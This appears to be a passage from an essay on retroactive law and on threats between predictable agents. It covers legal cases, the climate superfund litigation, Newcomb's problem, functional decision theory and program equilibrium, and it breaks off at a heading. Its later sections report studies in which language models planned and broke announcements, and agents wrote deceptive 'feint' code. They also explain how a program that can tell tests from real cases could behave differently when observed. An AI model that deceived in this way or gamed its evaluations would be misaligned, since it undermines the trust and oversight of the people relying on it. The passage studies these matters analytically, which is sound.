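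Many legal systems do apply a new law to past conduct when it reduces the penalty. Under the UN covenant, an offender benefits if a later law sets a lighter penalty. The European Court of Human Rights read the same principle into Article 7 in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), although the article does not mention it. Franco Scoppola had killed his wife. While his case was pending, a new Italian law allowed a sentence of 30 years instead of life if he accepted a simplified trial, and he did. Another change in the law then led to a life sentence. The Court held, by eleven votes to six, that he should have benefited from the law that allowed 30 years.

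The reasons for banning retroactive punishment do not apply to retroactive reductions, since nobody needs protection from an unexpectedly light sentence. It is also hard to justify making a prisoner serve ten years when the legislature now thinks two are enough. The United States nevertheless entered a reservation to the clause in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that gives offenders the benefit of a later, lighter penalty, because American law generally applies the penalty in force at the time of the offence. When Congress reduced sentences for crack cocaine in 2010, people already serving the old sentences could not ask for a reduction until another statute allowed it in 2018.

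The prospect of a milder law can weaken deterrence before the law is passed. If the landowner sees a 70% chance that the council will abolish the fine before the hearing, the expected penalty falls from 250 to 75, and the landowner fells the wood while felling is still an offence. German criminal law deals with an extreme form of this problem by making an exception for temporary laws, so that offences against them can still be punished after they expire. Otherwise, if a wartime price control were due to lapse in June, shopkeepers could ignore it from about April.

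A government can abuse leniency as well. In 2002 Silvio Berlusconi's government relaxed Italy's law on false accounting, and in 2005 a Milan court acquitted him of that offence because his alleged conduct was no longer a crime.

### The Nuremberg trials

The four main Allied powers agreed the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. It allowed the tribunal to try German leaders for war crimes, crimes against humanity, and planning or waging a war of aggression, which it called crimes against peace. Before the prosecution presented its evidence, the defence lawyers objected that no state had made aggressive war a crime when their clients started one, and that no law had set a penalty or created a court to impose it.

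The prosecution could answer this objection more easily for war crimes. The Hague Convention of 1907 already prohibited many of the acts, and courts had long punished soldiers for similar ones. In the Moscow Declaration of 1943, the Allies also warned that they would pursue the people responsible for atrocities, so anyone deciding whether to join in a massacre after that could take the threat into account.

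To convict defendants of aggressive war, the tribunal relied mainly on the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and dozens of other states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The defence could reply that the pact bound states, did not make war a crime and mentioned no punishment for individuals. The judges answered that the rule against retroactive punishment was a principle of justice, and that justice did not require them to spare men who had attacked neighbouring countries in breach of treaties and must have known it was wrong.

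In a 1947 article on the Nuremberg judgment, the Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen accepted that the tribunal's charter created individual responsibility retroactively, but he thought it more important to punish men who were morally responsible for the war. Critics argued for restraint because the victors had written the law, supplied the judges and tried only the losers. The judges seem to have been somewhat uneasy about the new charges concerning aggressive war. All twelve men they condemned to death had been convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity, while Rudolf Hess, convicted only on the aggressive war charges, received life imprisonment.

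It is harder to tell whether a German leader in 1939 could have predicted a trial than whether he knew he was doing wrong. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 had called for the former Kaiser to be tried, but the Netherlands refused to hand him over. The Allies had also named about 900 other suspects. German judges tried a dozen men in 1921 and convicted half of them. A cynic who knew that record would have expected very little punishment.

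Even a leader who foresaw exactly how the Nuremberg tribunal would punish aggressive war might still have started one. Senator Robert Taft, who condemned the verdicts in a speech in October 1946, doubted that the hangings would discourage aggressive war, because nobody starts such a war without expecting to win. Leaders face this punishment only if they lose, and those most likely to start a war are those who think defeat is unlikely.

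### The East German officials

After German reunification in 1990, prosecutors charged former East German leaders over the deaths of people shot or blown up by mines while trying to cross the border. Among them were Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler, who had held senior defence posts, and Egon Krenz, the last Communist party leader to rule the country. German courts sentenced the three to between five and a half and seven and a half years in prison, and they challenged their convictions at the European Court of Human Rights.

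In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), former East German leaders argued that East German law had permitted guards to shoot to prevent serious border offences. The state had rewarded guards for stopping escapes and had never prosecuted them for it. The leaders said they could not have foreseen their own trials, because nobody would have charged them either if East Germany had survived.

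The Court unanimously rejected this, relying largely on East Germany's own written law. Its constitution protected life, its border statute allowed firearms only as a last resort, and it had ratified the UN covenant, which protects life and the freedom to leave a country. The shoot-to-kill practice violated these rules, and the three men had helped to create it. In the Court's view, the German courts had applied existing law that the old government had ignored, rather than inventing an offence after the event. They had used West German law for sentencing where it was more lenient.

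The argument is strong against the leaders, because if officials could gain immunity by ignoring their own laws for long enough, the ban would protect the arbitrary government it exists to restrain. It is weaker against subordinates such as the border guard in a companion case, *K.-H.W. v. Germany*, who was 20 when he shot a swimmer in 1972. He had no part in making the policy, and his orders and political instruction told him to fire. The Court upheld his conviction, with three of the seventeen judges dissenting.

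The Court's idea of foreseeability also differs from the one that matters for incentives. The leaders could have read their constitution and seen that the killings were unlawful, but their incentive to obey it depended on how likely they thought enforcement was. For most of the state's existence, enforcement must have looked unlikely.

West Germany did try to raise that chance. In November 1961, three months after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, it opened an office in Salzgitter to record killings at the border and other abuses for use in later prosecutions. The office had no power over anyone in the East, but it warned guards and officials that their names were being recorded. It eventually recorded about 41,000 cases. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, demanded its closure in 1980, so he at least knew of the threat. It is impossible to know how many guards aimed to miss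 because of the threat.

### Paying for the past

Bans on retroactive criminal law make it important whether a law is classed as criminal or civil. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the US Supreme Court let Alaska put people on a public register of sex offenders for crimes committed before the register existed, because the majority classed registration as a civil measure to protect the public. A person who loses a job because of the register may see little difference between registration and punishment.

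Retroactive civil laws have to meet a much easier standard. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an executor had used a new tax deduction by buying shares and selling them to a company's employee share plan. The sale lost about $631,000 but cut the estate's tax bill by $2.5 million. Congress had not meant to allow this, and a year later it closed the loophole retroactively, from the date the deduction began. The Supreme Court upheld the change even though the executor had relied on the text of the statute, holding that taxpayers have no right to expect a tax rule to stay the same.

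In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before it passed. The Court accepted this liability as a reasonable way to place the costs of the disease on those who had profited from the miners' work. It said it would hesitate to approve the liability as a deterrent or as a way of assigning blame, since the companies might not have known of the danger.

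Recovering a cost and influencing an act are different aims. If cleaning up buried waste costs 100 and the firm pays 100, the state has recovered the whole cost, even if the firm never imagined it would have to pay. A perfect deterrent would recover nothing, because no firm would bury the waste.

The 1980 Superfund law, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, is mainly about who pays for cleanup. It can make a company pay for waste it dumped decades earlier, even if the company was not careless and broke no rule. In *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co.* (1986), a federal appeals court applied it to drums of chemical waste buried on a Missouri farm in 1971. The court thought Congress could rationally make the people who had created the waste and profited from it pay. Kaplow's incentive argument is another justification, but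 courts have not needed it to uphold the law.

Retroactive liability has limits even in civil law. In 1992 Congress required coal companies to pay for retired miners' health care, with the stated aim of stabilizing the miners' benefit plans. Eastern Enterprises had left the coal business in 1965, but the law made it responsible for more than 1,000 retirees, at an estimated total cost of $50 million to $100 million. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five Supreme Court justices found the law unconstitutional as applied to the company.

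The five justices who ruled for Eastern disagreed about why. Four said the law took property unconstitutionally because it severely burdened a company that could not have anticipated it and had done little to cause the problem. The fifth, Anthony Kennedy, thought the law took no specific property but was so retroactive that it violated due process, the guarantee against arbitrary treatment by the state. The four dissenters replied that Eastern had profited from the miners' work and had helped lead them to expect lifelong care. Clarence Thomas, one of the five, also said he was willing to reconsider *Calder v. Bull*, which limited the ex post facto ban to criminal law.

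### The climate superfund acts

In 2024 Vermont and New York applied the Superfund model to climate change. Vermont's act, passed in May, makes large fossil fuel companies pay part of the state's costs of adapting to a warmer climate, based on their production and refining from 1995 to 2024. NRDC's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law* reports that a lawyer defending the act at a hearing called it "a one-time financial assessment". New York's act charges companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions a total of $75 billion over 25 years, in proportion to their emissions from 2000 to 2024. Its stated purpose is also to pay for adaptation.

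Opponents describe both laws as punishment. West Virginia, which led the challenge to New York's act, complained in its attorney general's *West Virginia Secures Major Legal Victory against New York’s Climate Change Superfund* that the companies had been following the law throughout the period. The business groups suing Vermont say the state is imposing retroactive penalties arbitrarily and irrationally, according to Reason's *Lawsuit Challenges Vermont Climate Program* (2025).

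New York's act would be a poor way to influence past conduct. According to the news site ESG Dive, it originally covered emissions from 2000 to 2018, and the state later extended the period to 2024. Legislators introduced the bill in 2023, at least four years after every emission in the original period. Only the extension reached conduct that companies could have changed after seeing the bill.

The charge per barrel is also small. Suppose the companies charged were responsible for a total of 150 billion tons. They would then pay 50 cents a ton, or a little over 20 cents for a barrel of oil, which releases roughly 0.43 tons of carbon dioxide when burned. An oil company that had been certain of this charge in 2000 would hardly have pumped less. The effect could have been larger if many states had passed such laws and companies had foreseen them all.

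In court, New York argued that its act would not influence future conduct either. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026), the state said the act neither regulated emissions nor affected later production. This mattered because federal law largely controls air pollution that crosses state borders. Chief Judge Brenda Sannes rejected the argument on 31 August 2026. She followed a 2021 appeals court decision against New York City, which had sued oil companies over climate damage, and found "very little daylight" between that lawsuit and the act. She reasoned that an obligation to pay compensation can govern conduct, as *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* (2026), a post on the legal blog Gravel2Gavel, explains.

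She therefore held that the federal Clean Air Act preempted, or overrode, New York's law. According to the law firm Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026), it made no difference to her that New York charged only for past emissions. She also held that the state could not charge foreign producers, because that would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

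Both sides were partly right about incentives. A charge for emissions up to 2024 cannot reduce those emissions, but a company that receives one will reasonably expect another for what it produces now. That expectation could lead the company to produce less, even if the legislators wanted only the money.

Judge Sannes did not decide whether the act was unfairly retroactive. The 22 states suing New York had claimed in their complaint, summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *West Virginia v. James*, that the act's retroactivity violated due process. They had also challenged the act as a taking of property and an excessive fine. On 23 September another federal judge, Kevin Castel, ruled for the US government in a separate case and permanently barred New York from enforcing the act. He too relied on the Clean Air Act and foreign affairs. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate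 Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) reports that he dismissed the government's other claims without prejudice, so it can bring them again.

New York appealed against both rulings on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026). The appeals may depend on *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, in which the US Supreme Court is considering whether federal law blocks local governments in Colorado from suing oil companies over climate damage. The Court had not yet ruled on 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) discussed what its decision could mean for New York in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*. Vermont's act was still in force after the second New York ruling, though a federal judge there had heard the challenges to it in March.

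If New York wins its appeals, courts may still have to rule on retroactivity. The companies could compare themselves to Eastern Enterprises, since the state is charging a few firms a very large amount for old, lawful conduct. New York could reply that courts have accepted such charges under the Superfund law, and that most of these companies, unlike Eastern, are still in the business that caused the cost.

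## When the target can predict the punisher's choice

An oil company in 2000 could only guess whether New York would one day charge it for its emissions, and nothing the state's legislators decided in 2024 could change that guess. If the target can instead study exactly how the punisher makes decisions, its forecast will usually match what the punisher later does. Some decision theorists think this gives the punisher a reason to carry out a threat even if it will never face another target and has no reputation to protect.

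### Newcomb's problem

Their argument grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a player who faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the closed one. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box. Otherwise she left the closed box empty.

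Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the player can no longer change what is in the closed box, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. But players who take both boxes win an average of $11,000, because the predictor has usually left the closed box empty. Players who take just the closed box win an average of $990,000.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news if you learned you had done it. Leaving the $1,000 is very good news about what is in the closed box, so a player who follows the theory leaves it.

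Functional decision theory also recommends leaving the $1,000, but its reason is that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. The predictor has a working model of the player, so the player's procedure in effect runs twice, once in the predictor's head and once in the player's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which don't affect each other but will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both are working. A player who follows the theory therefore thinks that taking both boxes and finding a million could happen only through a rare error by the predictor.

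### Alice and Bob

In the example from LessWrong, Alice has read the source code of Bob, a program that will run later, and she decides now whether to leave him money. Alice is like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Bob is like the player. The money she might leave corresponds to the million, and the little Bob gives up to punish her corresponds to the $1,000 that the player gives up.

Suppose Bob starts running and finds that Alice has left him nothing. If he reasons causally, he expects that punishing her would only make him worse off. Alice can see this in his code, so she has no reason to fear him.

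If Bob follows functional decision theory, he asks what his decision procedure should produce when Alice hasn't paid, given that she worked through the same procedure before deciding. She would probably have foreseen the result, and would have paid if it was punishment and kept her money if it wasn't. Bob prefers to be paid, so he punishes her, even though this policy has already failed to make her pay.

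Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed, leads Bob to the same choice more directly. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best before it observed anything, whatever it later observes. Bob therefore does not reconsider when he discovers that Alice has paid nothing.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 even after seeing it. A player who can see the million knows what both boxes hold, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking everything. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000. Bob's position is more like this version than the original, because he knows what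 Alice has done before he decides.

They also consider an updateless causal agent, which chooses a whole policy before it observes anything. This agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version, because its policy affects what the predictor does. But it differs from the functional agent in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The updateless causal agent defects against an identical copy of itself, because its policy does not cause the copy's policy. The functional agent cooperates with its copy, because both policies come from the same source code.

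Bob seems to be more like one of these copies than like the player with the boxes. Alice reads his code before he runs, so her prediction and his later choice both come from that code, and his choice has no causal effect on anything in her time. If this is right, ignoring what he has observed is not enough to make Bob punish. He also has to think of his choice as determining what Alice's model of him produced.

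That idea is hard to make precise. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent would find out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. The answer seems clear for two working calculators. But if Alice has only a rough idea of Bob, based on a general belief about how programs like him behave, there is no agreed way to tell whether her idea depends on his decision in the sense the theory needs.

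### What an evidential Bob would do

Once Bob knows that Alice has paid nothing, punishing her gives him no further evidence about her choice. Under evidential decision theory, as under causal decision theory, he should therefore avoid the cost of punishing her. If Bob had to fix his response before finding out what she had done, ordinary evidential decision theory would favor punishing nonpayment, because being a punisher would be good evidence that she had paid. If he followed an updateless version of the theory, he would keep to that policy even after finding out. MacDermott and colleagues think this version could probably replace functional decision theory without needing an account of what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output.

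Many philosophers reject the evidential argument even when Bob doesn't yet know what Alice did. Their usual example is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people who enjoy smoking should give it up, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares this to giving up coffee because of a gene that makes people both enjoy coffee and develop cancer. Giving up coffee wouldn't change whether they have the gene, so they would only lose the coffee.

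Some defenders of evidential decision theory, such as Ellery Eells, reply that people who know their own desires already have this bad news. Someone who feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. This reply handles the smoking case, but an evidential agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Bob knew his own desires this well, he would presumably see no good news in punishing, whether or not he knew what Alice had done.

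In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) designed another case that they think Eells's defence cannot handle. An automated investor believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the investor will do. She demands $100 million if either there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse, and she explains these conditions in her message. An evidential investor pays, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. It therefore receives the demand 99.6% of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average. An investor that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average.

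Functional decision theory recommends smoking in the lesion case because the lesion does not contain a model of the smoker's decision. This is the main reason its supporters prefer it to evidential decision theory, although the two theories agree about the original Newcomb's problem.

### How accurate Alice has to be

Suppose that if Alice complies, she loses 50 and Bob gains 50, and that if Bob punishes her, she loses 100 and he loses 1. Before studying Bob, she thinks he is equally likely to have a policy of punishing defiance or a policy of never punishing. Let *h* be the chance that she predicts his policy correctly, whichever policy it is.

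When Alice predicts punishment, she is right with probability *h*, so she would lose an average of 100*h* by defying Bob. If *h* is above one half, this loss is more than 50, so she complies. When she predicts no punishment, she defies him.

If Bob's policy is to punish, he gains 50 when Alice predicts correctly and pays 1 when she makes a mistake. If his policy is never to punish, he gains 50 only when she mistakenly expects punishment. The punishing policy is better for him when

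50*h* − (1 − *h*) > 50(1 − *h*),

which is true when *h* is above 51/101, or about 0.505.

| Chance that Alice predicts correctly | Bob's average gain if he punishes | Bob's average gain if he never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 25.01 | 24.50 |
| 60% | 29.60 | 20.00 |
| 90% | 44.90 | 5.00 |
| 99% | 49.49 | 0.50 |

Alice only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss because Bob loses so little by punishing her. If he lost 50 instead of 1, she would have to be right two thirds of the time. The calculation at least supports Soares and Fallenstein's point that the predictor in Newcomb's problem does not have to be perfect. Their example is programmers who know an artificial agent well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

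But the figure of 0.505 depends heavily on Alice starting with even odds. Suppose she starts out thinking that only 1% of the programs Bob might be are punishers, and her predictions are 90% accurate. Out of 1,000 possible Bobs, she would identify 9 of the 10 punishers, but she would also mistake 99 of the other 990 for punishers. A prediction of punishment would be right only 9 times in 108, or about 8% of the time. She would defy Bob whatever she predicted, so punishing her would gain him nothing. With these starting odds, her accuracy would have to be above 99% for a prediction of punishment to make her comply.

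High accuracy is not enough to make punishment worthwhile for Bob, because Alice's prediction must also vary with his actual policy. Suppose she has heard frightening stories about programs like Bob and expects punishment 90% of the time, whether or not he is really a punisher. If he is one, she predicts his policy correctly 90% of the time. But he gains an average of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1 = 44.9 as a punisher and would gain 45 if he never punished, so he should not punish.

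If the stories made her expect punishment 90% of the time from a punisher and 80% from anyone else, the punishing policy would still earn Bob 44.9, but the other policy would earn him only 40. Punishing would be worthwhile even if the two expectations differed by just over a fifth of a percentage point. When punishing reduces Bob's payoff only slightly, his real policy needs only a small effect on her prediction, but it must have some effect. This requirement is similar to the one that punishment be conditional.

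A very harsh penalty can remove Bob's reason to be a real punisher. If the penalty were 1,000, Alice would comply whenever the chance of punishment was above 5%. Suppose she again starts at even odds and is 90% accurate. Even when she predicts that Bob will not punish, there is a 10% chance that he will, so she complies. Bob then gets his 50 under either policy. He would have a reason to punish only if she were more than 95% accurate, because then she would not comply when she predicted no punishment.

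### Why Bob would rather bluff

Bob does best if Alice expects punishment and he never has to carry it out. As Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2014 comment, an agent trying to blackmail someone would much rather be believed than spend resources on carrying out the threat, so the target needs to know the agent very well to be confident that it isn't bluffing.

If Alice were certain from the start that Bob was a punisher, she would dismiss any evidence to the contrary as a mistake. Bob could then drop the policy without losing her payment. So the threat gives Bob a reason to follow through only if Alice stays open to evidence that he won't.

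Asking Bob about his intentions will not help her much. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote down a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. Models that broke their word had usually planned to, and in the conditions with the most deception this was true in more than 90% of cases. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a good record in one setting is little guide to behavior in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as empty talk.

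Reading Bob's code is better than listening to him, provided the code Alice reads is the code that eventually runs. Soares and Fallenstein note that if an agent's owner could reprogram it after someone had copied it but before it acted, causal decision theory would recommend reprogramming it to defect. Anyone who controlled Bob's code after Alice had read it would have the same reason to delete the instruction to punish. If Bob will not run for thirty years, people have plenty of time to do this. Alice would need the code to be locked, or at least to know who could change it and what they wanted.

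Alice could also test Bob by running him on invented cases in which she has not paid. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a program that can tell a test from the real situation can behave differently in the two. If Bob is bluffing and can tell them apart, he would punish Alice in every test but spare her in the real case. Tests are therefore useful only if Bob can't distinguish them from the real case.

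The same paper contains a more general result about players with undetectable deviations. A player has these if they can replace any program with one that looks identical to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. When both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are the same as in the ordinary game, as if neither player could see the other's program. Bob, for example, could secretly substitute a program that doesn't punish, which would leave Alice's decision unchanged and save him 1 whenever she defied him. A partial view of his code is therefore no use to Alice if it leaves out the part that decides whether to punish.

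### How a prediction could depend on Bob's policy

Shared source code gives the clearest link. If Bob's decision procedure is deterministic, as Topper explains, it gives the same output for the same problem at any time or place. Alice could run a copy today and get the answer Bob will reach in thirty years, provided she gives it the same information he will have. This is hard to do, because by then Bob may know a great deal that Alice cannot guess. A procedure that tosses a coin is harder to predict, though Alice can still learn the odds.

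To simulate Bob, Alice only needs to be able to run his code, and he need not share any of hers. Because she moves first, she can tell the copy that she has paid nothing and see what it does. This is harder with a functional Bob, who decides partly by considering how Alice would have modelled him. Her simulation of him must then include his model of her, which includes her simulation of him, and this could go on forever.

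Alice could examine Bob's code without running it and try to prove that it punishes anyone who has not paid. A valid proof rules out a bluff in the code she examined, but there may be no proof short enough for her to find.

The link between the punisher's choice and the target's prediction is weakest when the prediction rests on long observation. If Alice has watched a hundred copies of Bob punish everyone who defied them, she has good reason to expect the next copy to do the same. But her prediction depends on the earlier copies' policies, and on the next copy's policy only if it decides in the same way. A copy that knew nobody would be watching could behave differently. A target also can't observe a new kind of agent that has never run, which is the situation in Roko's basilisk.

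### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have worked out some of these possibilities in detail for a game in which each player submits a computer program and each program can read the other before acting. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formally defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

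*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. In the ordinary game, a player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting against a cooperator. In the program game, any change to a player's program makes the opponent defect, so the most that player can then get is 0.

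This solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs of this kind will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, even though they follow the same rule. The paper shows that programs can cooperate without having identical code if they search for proofs about each other. One such program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

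When DupocBot faces a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Both find such a proof if they can search through long enough proofs, so both cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if they were provable. Neither program can be exploited, because any proof it finds is correct.

Programs can also simulate each other. To prevent endless simulation, Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that such programs respond identically to any two opponents that behave alike, which makes them more robust than programs that look for an exact copy. The paper also proves that simulation cannot produce every outcome that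 Tennenholtz's method can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

The same approach works for threats. Alice could submit a program that pays if Bob's program would punish her for not paying, and otherwise keeps the money. Bob then receives 50 if his program punishes nonpayment and nothing if it doesn't, so he has a reason to include the punishment. But it is equally stable for Alice's program never to pay and Bob's never to punish, so the theory alone doesn't settle whether she pays.

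A program's default action when it cannot prove anything also matters. Duclaux and colleagues studied DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, no matter how long a proof they can search for. Alice is like CupodBot if she pays unless she can prove that Bob won't punish her. Bob then has a reason to make his code hard to understand, whereas he would have a reason to make it clear if she paid only after proving that he would punish her.

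Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial knowledge of their opponents. They had eight programs play the prisoner's dilemma and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity each program could remove. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the programs required 80% confidence and learned about each other from behaviour, defection was the only stable outcome with 47% of the uncertainty removed. At 48%, cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. Programs that required certainty needed to know exactly which program they faced.

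These figures come from a small set of programs and would change with a different set. The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of certain proofs. But as in the calculation for Alice and Bob, the knowledge a player needs can be far from perfect, and how much is needed depends heavily on how cautious the players are.

### Language models that read each other's programs

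Few people could read a stranger's program well enough to play these games, but language models can. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand strategies written as code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, then ran the programs to check the answers.

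The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the names of the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time after they also replaced each remaining name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher.

The 88% accuracy is not directly comparable to the 50.5% in the example. If 88% of the programs had been cooperative, a model could have scored 88% by giving the same answer every time, without using the code. The models' results on scrambled code suggest that they did better than this, but an overall score does not measure how much their predictions changed with the program's real policy.

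In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one and see how the earlier matches had gone. When the new program ran, it also received the opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it would help.

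Only the deceptive agents often wrote feints, meaning code that seemed mainly intended to mislead an opponent. Feints are close to the bluff that Alice has to worry about, but they gained these agents little, as the agents did not score much higher than their opponents. A language model decided which programs contained feints, so the counts are only as reliable as its judgement.

The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. The agents still adapted to each other, and after the first match only 9.9% of programs showed no sign of responding to the opponent's previous program. The experiment supports the idea that models can read a strategy from its code, but it also suggests that they rely mainly on experience when they have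 it, and Alice would have none if she faced Bob only once.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a related approach, using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. An approximate reading may be good enough for cooperation when the programs' authors want them to be understood, but it is less reassuring when an author gains by misleading the reader, as Bob does.

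### Whether Bob could have committed himself

Causal decision theorists can accept that Bob would benefit if Alice expected him to punish. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent who could bind itself to take only the closed box, before the predictor made her forecast, would do so. In the transparent version of the problem, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this commitment would raise the agent's average winnings from about $11,000 to $990,010. But causal decision theorists deny that an agent who made no commitment should act as if it had, since leaving the $1,000 once the boxes are full only loses the agent $1,000.

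The same reply applies to a one-off threat. A causal punisher should either commit to the threat beforehand or drop it. Bob could not commit beforehand because he did not exist when Alice decided.

Bob's programmer may have had that chance. If she wanted Bob to receive the money, wrote his code before Alice read it and could not change it later, then according to causal decision theory she should have made him a punisher. Bob would then be an automatic device, like the bank that holds the landowner's deposit, and his threat could be explained without functional decision theory.

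Functional decision theory implies the stronger claim that Bob should punish even if nobody built the threat into him. MacDermott and colleagues explain that this idea is attractive because an agent that always acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act gets the same results as one that did commit, without needing an opportunity to commit. Bob could reason this way on his first day.

Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that winning does not make them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are rigged. A predictor could give money only to people who always choose the alphabetically first option, but this would not make alphabetical order a good way to decide. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because her payout depends only on what she predicts players will do, however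 they decide, so anyone can win the million by predictably leaving the $1,000.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the game is unfair. But, as Gauthier's early argument did for the council, it gives Bob a good reason to be a punisher and a less obvious reason to punish once the threat has failed. If Alice predicted perfectly and responded to her predictions, a punishing Bob's threat would never fail, and the disagreement would make no practical difference to him. If she is right 90% of the time, his threat fails one time in ten, and he then has to carry out a punishment that leaves him worse off and gains him nothing from her.

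Alice can predict Bob much more easily if the threat is written into his code than if he will work out for himself whether to punish. In the second case, she would have to know, before he exists, which decision theory he will follow.

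## When refusing to comply defeats the threat

Bob may be able to predict Alice as well as she can predict him. Suppose she would leave him nothing, whatever she read in his code. If he knows this, he has no reason to be a punisher, because punishing her would cost him 1 and wouldn't get him the 50 he wants. But if he misjudges her and punishes her, she loses 100, twice what paying would have cost.

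Soares and Fallenstein invented two blackmail cases that test whether such a policy is wise. In both, the punishment is automatic once the blackmailer has started it, so only the target's response is in doubt.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

A researcher has the source code of an automated investor and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a threat. She has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once she releases the virus, it will stop only if the investor sends her $100 million within 24 hours. She dreads the crash, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the investor will pay.

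If the virus is already out, an investor that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the investor would refuse to pay even then, she foresees that too and does not release it, so the investor loses nothing.

As in Newcomb's problem, a causal investor would gladly commit in advance, in this case to refusing. Without that commitment, it pays once the virus is out. An updateless investor would refuse with or without a commitment.

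Refusal can work even if the researcher makes mistakes. Let *b* be the chance that she threatens an investor that would pay, and *e* the chance that she threatens one that would refuse. In millions of dollars, paying loses 100*b* on average and refusing loses 150*e*. Refusing is better if *e* is less than two thirds of *b*, for example if she threatens refusers 60% as often as payers. If she can't tell them apart, *e* equals *b* and paying is better.

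### Retro Blackmail

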